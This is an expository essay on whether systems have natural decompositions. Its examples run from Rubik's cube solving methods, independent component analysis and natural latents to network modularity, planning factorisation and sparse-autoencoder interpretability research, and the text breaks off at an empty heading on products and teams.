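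Some subgroups are more convenient than others. The positions with the top layer solved form a subgroup too, but a person working on the rest of the cube has to keep disturbing and restoring the top layer. Thistlethwaite defined his subgroups by the turns they allow, so his solver never has to undo earlier progress.

The structure of the cube thus rules out most stopping points but leaves several good ones. The four-stage method needs about 1.8 million table entries and, with complete tables, at most 45 moves. The two-stage method has nearly 22 billion cases and needs at most 12 + 18 = 30 moves. Reid (1995), in *two stage filtration*, reports checking every case of its first stage in 47 minutes on what he calls a very fast machine. The four-stage method is better when computer memory is limited, but the two-stage method is better for finding short solutions. Neither limit is the lowest possible,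 since 20 moves are always enough.

A two-stage solver could also end its first stage at any position that quarter turns of the left and right faces and half turns of the top and front can produce. The two stages then have 8,868,372,480 and 4,877,107,200 cases. These multiply to the same total as Kociemba's but add up to about 14 billion, which is a smaller sum than his, so this split is better by that count. But Kociemba's subgroup is unchanged by sixteen rotations and reflections of the cube, while the other subgroup is unchanged by only four. Reid used these symmetries to reduce Kociemba's first stage from 2.2 billion cases to 170 million, a saving the other split can't match. Which split is better depends on whether the programmer is willing to write the extra code to use the symmetries.

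### Parts that nobody can see

A solver can see every piece of the cube, but researchers often have only measurements that mix several hidden parts together. They call the parts *identifiable* if the available data determine them uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as reordering them or flipping their signs.

Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with unknown weights. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for a way to unmix the recordings so that the resulting signals are statistically independent. After some standard rescaling, the only thing left to find is a rotation. To see when that is possible, take two hidden signals s₁ and s₂ and rotate them by 45 degrees:

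u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

First let each hidden signal be +1 or −1 with equal probability. If s₁ and s₂ are both +1, then u = √2 and v = 0. If they differ, u = 0 and v is either √2 or −√2. So u and v are uncorrelated but not independent, because v is never 0 when u is 0. A researcher who tests for independence can reject this rotation, and every other one except quarter turns, which only swap the signals or change their signs.

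Now let s₁ and s₂ follow independent *Gaussian* distributions, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread. The probability density of a pair is proportional to

exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

and since u² + v² = s₁² + s₂², the density of u and v has exactly the same form. They are independent Gaussian signals as well. The same is true after a rotation by any other angle, so no amount of data can show which pair is the original one. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem in statistics, and explain that ICA avoids it by relying on signals that aren't Gaussian. ICA can tolerate one Gaussian signal but not two. Speech works well because it consists of many quiet moments and a few loud ones.

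Test scores are often close to Gaussian. A psychologist who explains them by verbal and numerical ability can rotate these two factors by 45 degrees to get general ability and a leaning towards numbers, and both pairs fit the scores equally well. In the microphone example, two people really were talking, so failing to separate them would be ignorance that anyone in the room could correct. It is less clear that either pair of abilities is the true one, and a teacher choosing students for a mathematics course may have a good reason to prefer one pair that doesn't apply to a headteacher awarding a general prize.

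### When the mixing isn't a weighted sum

Few systems mix their parts by simple addition. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing can follow any function at all, there are always infinitely many solutions. They published a fuller version in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes a construction that makes the difficulty plain. Take any two measurements x₁ and x₂, and define

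g(x₁,x₂) = the probability of a value of at most x₂ among cases with the same x₁.

For example, let x₁ be a person's height and x₂ their weight. Then g is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Tall people weigh more, but at every height a tenth of people are in the lowest tenth for that height. So the percentile is independent of height, and the two together determine the weight. By this test, height is one of the hidden parts. But we could equally start with weight and use the height percentile among people of the same weight, and then weight would be a hidden part. The paper calls it absurd that independence alone would let us treat any measurement as an independent component. Non-Gaussian signals don't help here, because a nonlinear method can stretch each part to fit any distribution.

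Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the argument to neural networks that describe images. Researchers had hoped that a network could learn a *disentangled* description from unlabelled images, with a separate number for each thing that varies, such as an object's position, size or colour. Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of independent factors can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on all the old ones while the images keep exactly the same distribution. A method that is given only the images therefore can't distinguish the original factors from the remixed ones.

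A network might still find the right factors in practice, if it happens to favour the kind that real images have. To test this, the researchers trained 12,600 networks, using six methods on seven sets of images with known factors, including simple shapes, cars, and shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*. They gave each method six settings for how strongly to push towards separate factors, and used 50 random starting points for each setting. They then scored the results with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, method and setting together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.

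So a network could learn a noticeably different decomposition from the same images just by starting with different random numbers. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without knowing the true factors. The setting that did best on one set of images by one measure did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time when they used it on other images with another measure. When they changed only the random starting numbers, the figure was 80.7%.

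These results are evidence against the idea that any competent learner can find the parts of ordinary data. They are weaker evidence about the world itself, since six similar methods might all have missed something that a different method could find. Most of the images were also artificial, and the "true" factors were the ones their makers had chosen to vary. A later version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another. So even people who know the true factors can disagree about how well a network has separated them.

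Knowing the order of the measurements in time can make the parts identifiable again, as can other kinds of extra information. Suppose two hidden Gaussian signals have the same spread, but the first has a correlation of 0.9 between one day and the next and the second only 0.1. On any single day, the rotated signals u and v are independent. But the correlation between today's u and tomorrow's v is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, whereas in the original pair neither signal helps to predict the other. A researcher who knows the order of the measurements can therefore rule out a rotation that would fit the same measurements in random order. This doesn't work if both signals have the same correlations over time, because the rotated pair then has the same statistics as the original.

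Hyvärinen's annotated list of publications includes methods from 2016 and 2017 that use time in this way for nonlinear mixtures and provably recover the hidden parts under certain assumptions. He and Pajunen had already proposed another solution, restricting the functions that can do the mixing. Later methods use an extra observed variable, such as a class label for each measurement, and require the hidden signals to vary enough from class to class. Locatello and colleagues recommend letting the learner act on its surroundings or giving it a few hints about which images belong together.

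A defender of the domain-fixed view can point out that people and animals have all of this information. They watch things move, and they push them to see what happens. The impossibility results apply to a learner that has only unordered snapshots. But a researcher who adds an assumption about time or the mixing gets a unique answer only because of that assumption, and must check that it is true of the system being studied.

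### A summary that every observer must have

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies when two observers who model the world differently must still share a concept. Alice and Bob observe two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the connection between the parts with an unobserved summary, or *latent variable*. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's summary can work out hers, whatever summary Bob chooses.

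Her summary must meet two conditions:

1. *Mediation*: once we know the summary, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
2. *Redundancy*: we can work out the summary from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a summary that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either one (redundancy). Once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing more about the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other (mediation).

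Suppose Bob's summary also satisfies mediation, but not necessarily redundancy. Then X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Bob's summary. Alice's summary is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, and the two functions always give the same value. Two independent quantities can only be equal every time if neither of them varies, so once we know Bob's summary, Alice's has only one possible value. Bob may be tracking the temperature in Fahrenheit, or the temperature together with yesterday's football results, but he can't explain the connection between the two chunks without including the temperature.

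The reverse also holds, so natural latents are the only summaries with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his summary, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know X₁, or he could use X₂. If Alice's summary has to follow from either choice, it must satisfy redundancy. If Alice and Bob both have a natural latent, each latent determines the other, so a natural latent is unique apart from relabelling. This uniqueness theorem doesn't depend on the observers' memory or search methods.

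The conditions rarely hold exactly, because an exact natural latent requires some feature of X₁ to equal some feature of X₂ with certainty and to account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove an approximate version. If Bob's summary falls short of mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's falls short of redundancy by ε₂ bits, then someone who knows Bob's summary has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In their example, Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most flips in each batch were heads. If every bias is equally likely at first, the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result. Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

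The guarantee is much weaker when each part contains little evidence. Suppose the heating in a building is equally likely to be on or off, and each of two rooms has one sensor that is wrong 5% of the time. Whether the heating is on fully explains the correlation between the sensors. But one reading leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the heating, so the theorem allows 0.57 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact that contains only one bit. With nine such sensors in each room, the limit falls below a thousandth of a bit. So we should expect natural latents where each part of a system has many traces of the same thing, as with molecules and temperature.

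Many design problems aren't like that. If the kitchen and bathroom plumbing on a street nearly always share a wall or nearly always don't, an inspector could find out which by looking at either room, and this fact would be a natural latent. But if sharing a wall saves the owners so little on pipes that the two choices match in only 70% of homes, nothing the inspector can read reliably from either room explains the connection. The planners still need an interface, but this theorem doesn't establish that there is only one good summary to put in it.

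Wentworth and Lorell don't estimate how often natural latents exist, but they cite signs that different minds arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, researchers using sparse autoencoders find concepts in neural networks that people recognise, and engineers can merge parts of separately trained networks. This makes shared concepts plausible, but it is only indirect evidence for natural latents. Babies and adults have similar brains and needs, and many neural networks learn from similar data by similar methods. These similarities could lead them to share even concepts that fail the two conditions.

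The theorem also requires Bob's summary to explain the connection completely or nearly completely. A student who knows roughly how one chunk of gas relates to another may have no concept from which we could recover the temperature. The student's model would be worse than Alice's, but people often get by with worse models.

The most important assumption for the dispute about decomposition is that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. The theorem then determines the summary that links the parts, which is close to an interface, but it doesn't determine how to divide the observations in the first place.

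Comparing decompositions can still help. Suppose again that Simon's building has two cubicles in each of two rooms, that the wall between the rooms insulates perfectly, and that the rooms' temperatures vary independently. After several hours, an analyst who divides the building by room needs no summary to connect the parts, because we can't infer anything about one room from the other. An analyst who puts one cubicle from each room into each part needs two temperatures, one for each room, to explain how the parts are connected. Dividing by room is therefore better for anyone who wants the smallest interface.

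With four such rooms and two analysts, there are six ways to give each analyst two rooms, and none of them needs a summary, so the analysts might choose by who has the shorter walk. But the division into all four rooms is unique. If the cubicles fall into independent groups in two different ways, the overlaps between those groups are also independent. Everyone who keeps dividing will therefore end up with the same four rooms, just as everyone who keeps factorising 60 ends up with the same primes.

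## Can a method find the natural decomposition?

The analysts in Simon's building agree on the four rooms because the rooms are completely independent. Few systems have parts this independent, so engineers and scientists use methods that look for the best approximate division. If natural decompositions exist, different methods should find the same ones, and so should repeated runs of a single method.

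### Reordering the matrix

Don Steward worked out a procedure for ordering the tasks in a dependency matrix. Suppose someone building a shed has to choose a site, design the frame, design the roof, lay the foundations and order the timber. She puts choosing the site first, because it needs nothing from the other tasks. She puts laying the foundations and ordering the timber last, because no other task needs them. Neither rule applies to the remaining two tasks, so she follows the dependencies backwards from one of them until she returns to a task she has already passed. The two tasks form a loop, because the frame has to carry the roof and the roof has to fit the frame. She treats the loop as a single task and carries on.

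Once somebody has filled in the matrix, this method does discover a decomposition. Two tasks are in the same loop exactly when each depends on the other, directly or through other tasks, so two engineers with the same matrix will always find the same loops. A computer can find them quickly even among thousands of tasks.

But the builder still has to deal with the loop. Steward's answer was *tearing*, in which the builder guesses one result, works out the others from it, and then checks the guess. She can start with the frame if she has built tiled roofs before and can guess the roof's weight, or with the roof if she already has a ready-made frame in mind. The matrix doesn't record which result she can guess well.

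The procedure doesn't help with the six decisions about a kitchen and a bathroom. Every dependency runs both ways, and a chain of dependencies leads from each decision to every other, so all six are in one loop. Engineers divide a loop by *clustering*, which looks for blocks with many marks inside them and few outside. One rule gives each mark inside a block a penalty equal to the size of that block, and each mark outside the blocks a penalty equal to the size of the whole matrix. The total penalty is 12 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 48 for the division by rooms, 6 × 2 + 8 × 6 = 60 for the division with a plumber, and 4 × 3 + 10 × 6 = 72 for the division into {a,d,e} and {b,c,f}. A computer moves elements between blocks and keeps the moves that lower the total.

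The result also depends on what counts as a dependency. In 1994, Thomas Pimmler and Steven Eppinger studied a car's climate control system by rating the interactions between pairs of components from −2 (harmful) to +2 (necessary), with separate ratings for space, energy, information and materials. The condenser, for example, exchanges refrigerant with the compressor, but it also sits near the radiator in the same stream of air. Engineers who care most about the refrigerant will group the condenser with the compressor, those who care most about the air will group it with the radiator, and both groupings can be correct.

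### Scoring the groups in a network

Scientists who study networks of friends, proteins or web pages usually can't ask an engineer for ratings. Many of them use the *modularity score*, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. Let m be the number of lines in the network. For each group, let L be the number of lines inside it, and let k be the number of line ends at its members, so that a line inside the group counts twice. The score is

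Q = sum over groups of [ L/m − (k/2m)² ].

L/m is the share of all lines that fall inside the group. The other term is roughly the share that would fall inside it if somebody cut every line in half and rejoined the ends at random. In the network of six decisions, m is 7, and each room has L = 3 and k = 7. The division by rooms therefore gets

Q = 2 × [ 3/7 − (7/14)² ] ≈ 0.36.

The groups {a,d,e} and {b,c,f} have only one line inside each, which gives 2 × [ 1/7 − 1/4 ] ≈ −0.21. The division with a plumber gets 0.08, and putting everything in one group always gets 0.

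A simple way to look for a high Q is to start with every decision in its own group and keep making the merger that raises Q the most. Here the computer merges a with b and then adds c, and likewise merges e with f and then adds d. Merging the two rooms would lower Q by 0.36, so it stops with the division by rooms. On larger networks, an early merger can rule out a better result. Ulrik Brandes and colleagues proved in 2008 that finding the maximum Q is NP-hard.

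Even the division with the highest possible Q can be strange. Imagine ten rooms around a courtyard, each with three decisions that all depend on one another, and a single dependency between each room and the next, for 40 dependencies in total. Treating each room as a group gives Q = 0.65, but merging the rooms into five neighbouring pairs gives 0.675. Merging two neighbouring rooms lowers Q if there are fewer than eight rooms and raises it if there are more than eight, although the number of other rooms has no effect on how strongly those two are linked. Network scientists call this the *resolution limit*.

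There are also two ways to pair up all ten rooms in the courtyard, and they tie for the highest score. If a planner may pair up some neighbours and leave other rooms alone, there are 123 possible groupings, all scoring between 0.65 and 0.675. The number of groupings multiplies by about 1.6 with each extra room. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, found that this is typical. The number of distinct high-scoring groupings usually grows exponentially, and usually none clearly scores highest. This explains why quick methods so often find a high score but can disagree about the groups.

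They suggest combining information from many of these solutions, which works well in the courtyard. All 123 groupings keep each room's three decisions together and differ only in which rooms they pair. A defender of the domain-fixed view could say that the rooms are the natural parts and the pairs are a side effect of the score. That seems right for this network, but we can see it only because we compared many solutions instead of relying on the best one.

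### A karate club with several right answers

Researchers often check whether a method has found the right groups by comparing its output with something they already know about the members, such as their department or political party. The standard example is a university karate club of 34 people that Wayne Zachary studied in the 1970s. The club split in two after its instructor and its president quarrelled. Many methods recover the two factions almost perfectly from the network of friendships among members.

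However, the factions don't have the highest modularity. They score below 0.38, while a division into four groups scores about 0.42. *Automatic detection of multilevel communities* (2022) divides the club into four groups at one level and five at another, and suggests that real networks may have more continuous levels of grouping than the artificial ones researchers use for testing.

These finer groups could still be parts of the factions, but another grouping splits both factions. Brian Karrer and Newman showed in 2011 that grouping people by similar patterns of friendship can put the few best-connected members in one group and everybody else in the other. The instructor and the president, who led opposite sides, are then in the same group. The factions are more useful for predicting who will leave together, while the well-connected group is more useful for spreading news through the club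 with a few telephone calls.

In *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) argue that a known attribute, such as faction, is not the same as the true grouping. A method that fails to recover the attribute may have found a different pattern that is also real. They also prove that no algorithm can uniquely solve the problem of finding groups, and that no algorithm is best for all versions of it.

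The theorem about the best algorithm is weaker evidence against natural decompositions than it may seem. It is one of the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which compare methods across every possible problem, including those where nobody expects a method to do well because the groups have nothing to do with the lines in the network. *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection* (2019) points out that the original proof was inexact, because its measure of success favoured some answers in advance, and proves an exact version with a different measure. It also notes that researchers can do better than average by making assumptions about the problems they expect to meet. If the systems people care about are mostly near-decomposable, as Simon believed, a method designed for such systems could work well on nearly all of them. But the researcher has to supply that assumption, since no algorithm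 can check it from the network alone.

### Asking the people who built it

Software seems to offer a better test, because its builders can say how they divided it. Joshua Garcia, Igor Ivkovic and Nenad Medvidovic used this in 2013 to compare six automatic methods for recovering a program's architecture from its code. They judged the methods against eight architectures of open-source systems that people had recovered and carefully verified. Some methods group files by how they depend on each other, and others also use the words in the code. Two methods usually did better than the rest, but the researchers found even the best one's accuracy surprisingly low.

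One of their measures, MoJoFM, counts how many steps it takes to turn the computer's grouping into the verified one, where a step either moves one file or joins two groups. It then compares this number with the most steps that any grouping could need:

MoJoFM = 100% × (1 − steps needed / most steps possible).

Suppose the builders of the six-decision system confirm that they divided it by rooms. Turning any other grouping into theirs takes at most four steps. If a computer returns {a,b}, {c,d} and {e,f}, the correction takes two steps, moving c to the first group and joining d to the last, so the score is 50%. If it returns {a,d,e} and {b,c,f}, the correction also takes two steps, moving a and f, so the score is the same. Yet the first division saves as much search as the builders' own, while the second is the worst we have considered. A low score therefore shows that the computer did not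 find the builders' division, but not that the one it found is bad.

On the design-choice view, we should expect low scores. Parnas divided his index by which decisions were likely to change, and those expectations can't be recovered just from which files use which. A defender of the domain-fixed view can answer that builders may divide their programs badly, so a method that found the natural parts would produce a different division from theirs. Both replies are reasonable, so this kind of experiment does less to settle the dispute than it first seems to. It does show that the available methods can't replace asking the developers.

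### Rewriting a planning problem

In automated planning, a computer can check its decomposition exactly. Suppose a truck has to get from place 1 to place 4, and can go through either 2 or 3. A programmer would normally describe its position with one variable that has four values. Wehrle, Sievers and Helmert (2016), in *Graph-Based Factorization of Classical Planning Problems*, replace this with two variables, x and y, which both start at 0:

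| Position | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The four possible drives now become two actions, "set x to 1" and "set y to 1". The truck must do both, in either order. A planner that uses this fact can ignore one of the two routes, which it had no basis for doing when the map was just four places and four roads.

The general method is to draw a network of a variable's values, with an arrow for each possible change, and look for smaller networks whose *Cartesian product* is the original. In such a product, each change affects exactly one of the smaller networks. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that a network of this kind has only one finest factorisation, just as a whole number has only one prime factorisation. A computer can find the network's factorisation in time proportional to the network's size. It must then check that the actions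 to be combined also have the same conditions and effects on everything else in the problem. If they do, the rewritten problem has exactly the same solutions, with the same costs.

Wehrle and colleagues extend the truck example to 2ⁿ positions that factorise into n yes-or-no variables. With ten variables, one method that skips equivalent orders has to visit only 11 states instead of 1,024.

This is close to an ideal case for the domain-fixed view, since there is one answer and a quick way to find it. But the method rarely applies. The researchers searched the problems from international planning competitions up to 2014 and found five sets with variables whose networks could be factorised, including versions of Sokoban and Tetris. All five failed the check on the combined actions. To demonstrate the method, the researchers had to change one of them, Visitall, in which a robot must visit every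 square of a grid. In the original, moving to a square also marks it as visited. They made these two separate actions, which allowed the robot's position to be split into parts. On one problem, a search that skipped equivalent orders generated about 2.5 million states in 14.4 seconds before the split, and 93,613 states in 0.6 seconds after it.

So the method found the decomposition only after people had rewritten the problem to have one. A small addition can also remove the decomposition. If the truck has to drive on from place 4 to place 5, the network no longer factorises exactly. The problem still has a useful description with three yes-or-no variables, where the last drive requires both x and y to be 1, but Wehrle and colleagues leave open how to compute such descriptions. Mathematicians get a unique decomposition by requiring an exact product, but most practical problems have only an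 approximate one.

### Units inside a neural network

Researchers trying to understand neural networks have no builder to ask and no exact test. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and changes them layer by layer. The obvious units are the neurons, each of which supplies one number. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *The Plan* treats this as a sign that researchers have chosen their units instead of discovering them. Wentworth makes the same complaint about directions in activation space and simple components of the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. He says that in each case somebody picked a structure that was easy to measure and treated it as natural.

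*Sparse autoencoders* are the best-known attempt to let a method find the units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is how strongly that direction is present. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the sum close to x while keeping most of the f's at zero. Researchers call these directions *latents* or *features*. They then read the texts in which a direction is active and try to work out what it represents.

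Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether these features are the natural parts. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They compared eight dictionaries for the small language model GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the sum came closer to x. Features that had no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve it, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The dictionary with 1,536 features had 657 such features, including one for the phrase "make sure".

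A larger dictionary does not solve the problem, because its features are no longer atomic. The researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary and found that it could roughly rebuild them from 2,304 simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein split into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The simpler directions explained only 55% of the variation in the large dictionary, but they were similar to the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size as the simpler set.

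Some of this comes from how training scores a dictionary. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features represents a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so it needs only one at a time. Training rewards using few features at once, so a large dictionary will tend to learn "blue square" even if the network represents colour and shape separately. As with the rooms around the courtyard, the score can favour parts that the system doesn't have. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits their task.

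### Running the same method twice

Two dictionaries of different sizes might disagree just because they describe the network at different levels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, removed that excuse by changing only the random numbers with which training began. They paired up the features of two dictionaries so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its directions for reading and for writing activations led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees.)

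For a small model, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared, compared with only 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear meanings, so a researcher who had trained just one dictionary would have had little reason to doubt them.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with a more encouraging result. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar one. About 52% of the features turned up in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing stable features made the autoencoder's reconstructions much less accurate and the model's predictions worse, while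 removing four times as many unstable features had a smaller effect on both.

The unstable features together occupied much the same region of activation space in each dictionary, so they were not just noise, but each dictionary divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders nearly always recovered the other 80, but a given feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. This is the same kind of ambiguity as with two Gaussian signals. The researchers claim that this mechanism is enough to produce unstable features, not that it produces all of them.

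They also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found almost no stable features. But automatic explanations of the features could still score highly, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a feature is natural, and the feature's reappearance in other runs is better evidence.

Agreement between runs is still not conclusive, because it can come from the method's own bias. Every computer that maximises modularity will pair up the ten rooms around the courtyard. In an older type of sparse autoencoder, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, compared with 52% stable and 10% unstable for the type in the main experiment, but the older type's sums were less accurate. If agreement between runs were the only test, researchers would have to prefer the less accurate description. The result therefore supports a moderate version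 of the domain-fixed view, in which a trained network has some parts that almost any run of this method will find and some regions with no preferred way of dividing them.

### Dividing the weights

Other researchers think activations are the wrong place to look. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that because training changes a network's weights, it is natural to look for the network's mechanisms there. The singular value decomposition can already split any table of weights into a sum of simple pieces at right angles to each other. Apart from ties, everyone who uses this method gets the same pieces, but those pieces may not be the network's mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that the method can't identify mechanisms that share the same dimensions, as many in a neural network seem to, or mechanisms that extend over several layers.

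That paper proposed a different approach, in which training finds pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible in use on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, found it too expensive and too sensitive to its settings, and replaced it with a version that could handle slightly larger networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a third version to a language model with 67 million weights. It works in four steps:

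1. Write each table of weights as a sum of many simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction.
2. Train a helper network to estimate how much each piece matters for a given input.
3. Switch off the pieces that supposedly don't matter, fully or partly, including in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.
4. Adjust the pieces and the helper so that the model's output changes little, while as few pieces as possible matter for each input.

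The third step prevents the method from creating narrow pieces. If the method replaced one real mechanism with a hundred specialised copies and treated only one as relevant to each input, many of the other copies would still sometimes be switched on during training. Their combined output would be too large and point in the wrong direction. The researchers tested this by allowing the method half, one, two and four times the usual number of pieces, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 in every case. Comparable dictionary methods used more features whenever more were allowed.

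This seems like good evidence that the number of parts is natural, but the parts themselves varied between runs. The researchers ran each method with different random numbers and measured how similar each piece or feature was, on average, to its closest match in the other run. The dictionary methods in their comparison were *transcoders*, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does.

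| Method | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Transcoders, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Weight pieces, directions read | 0.52 |
| Weight pieces, directions written | 0.48 |
| Transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Weight pieces before training | about 0.13 |

Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has a range of equally good decompositions rather than a single true one. They think it matters more that the pieces are faithful to how the network works than that the method finds the same pieces each time. By that standard, the method has partly succeeded. When the researchers switched off the unimportant pieces at random, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. But when a computer searched longer for harmful combinations of pieces to switch off, the output broke down completely.

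The pieces do support one part of Wentworth's complaint. Researchers have usually studied a model's attention layers, which move information between words, one *attention head* at a time, because engineers build the layers out of heads. Most of the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found in these layers were spread over several heads, so dividing the layers by head would split many of them, much as the headings in Alexander's list split the village's problems with cattle. But Bushnaq and colleagues also chose to build everything from the simplest possible pieces of weight tables, and Wentworth lists simple components of weights among the units that people choose too readily. He could say that they chose better units but still didn't discover the natural ones.

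### When several parts can do the job

Even researchers who agree on the units may be unable to say which ones perform a particular task. In a demonstration by the AI company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons made a model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change needs, using different models and groups of neurons. He wrote two-step questions, such as one where a model must work out that the film's main character is Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the first step, such as who the main character is. He then repeated this with every subset of the 12, for 4,096 tests per question.

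Replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. But all 12 were rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough, so there is no unique set of neurons that produces the answer to those questions.

This doesn't rule out a natural group of 12. A four-engine aeroplane may be able to fly on any two engines, but all four are still parts of it. The neurons' effects mostly added up, so any few with enough combined effect could change the answer. Separate subsets were also more common when the model was less sure of its answer at the start. They appeared in 13 of those 15 cases and in 4 of the 13 others, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. A small effect is enough to change a doubtful answer, and many subsets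 can produce one. Researchers who stop looking after finding one group that works may miss others that also work.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces many failures in the field to this habit of reporting one explanation when the data fit several. It recommends describing all the explanations that fit and asking which further tests would narrow the set. For the rooms around the courtyard, that would mean reporting that each room's decisions belong together but that the pairing of rooms is undecided. This is less satisfying than a single diagram, but it separates the structure the method discovered from any arbitrary choices it made.

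*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. It proposes judging decompositions by how well they help people understand, predict and change what a network does. By this standard, someone who wants to predict a model's ordinary behaviour should start with the features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in nearly every run, since those have the largest effects. The unstable features tend to respond to rare word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Someone looking for an odd string of characters that triggers bad behaviour might need these features, and would have to train several dictionaries to find them.

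## What happens when software and organisations are divided differently

Programmers decide how to divide a program, whereas nobody designed the division of labour inside GPT-2. Sometimes programmers divide the same program twice. In 1998 the software company Netscape published the source code of its web browser under the name Mozilla, and later that year developers redesigned it to make it more modular. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) measured the browser before and after the redesign and compared it with the operating system Linux.

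Their main measure was *propagation cost*, the average share of a system's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or indirectly. Suppose a program has three files, and file A uses B, which uses C. A change to C could affect all three files, a change to B could affect B and A, and a change to A could affect only A. That is six of nine possible effects, so the propagation cost is 67%. If A used C directly instead of B, there would still be two dependencies, but the propagation cost would fall to 5/9, or 56%. If C also used A in the original chain, a change to any file could affect all three, and the propagation cost would rise to 100%. Propagation cost therefore depends on the pattern of the dependencies as well as their number.

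Mozilla's propagation cost fell from about 17% to under 3%. In a program of 1,000 files, a change to an average file could then affect fewer than 30 files instead of about 170. Linux was more modular than Mozilla before the redesign and less modular afterwards.

The program was a web browser before and after the redesign, so browsing the web can't have required all the original dependencies between its parts. This is good evidence that developers have a lot of freedom over how strongly the parts of a program depend on each other. But a defender of the domain-fixed view can say that the redesign removed dependencies the job never needed, and so uncovered a structure that was already there.

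Propagation cost can't settle this, because it doesn't measure where the boundaries are. A chain in which A uses B and B uses C scores 67%, and so does one in which C uses A and A uses B. Two teams could both have brought Mozilla below 3% with completely different modules. If several teams independently redesigned the same browser and arrived at the same modules, that would support the domain-fixed view, but Mozilla's developers redesigned it once, so nobody knows whether another team would have chosen the same modules.

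### Do products copy the teams that make them?

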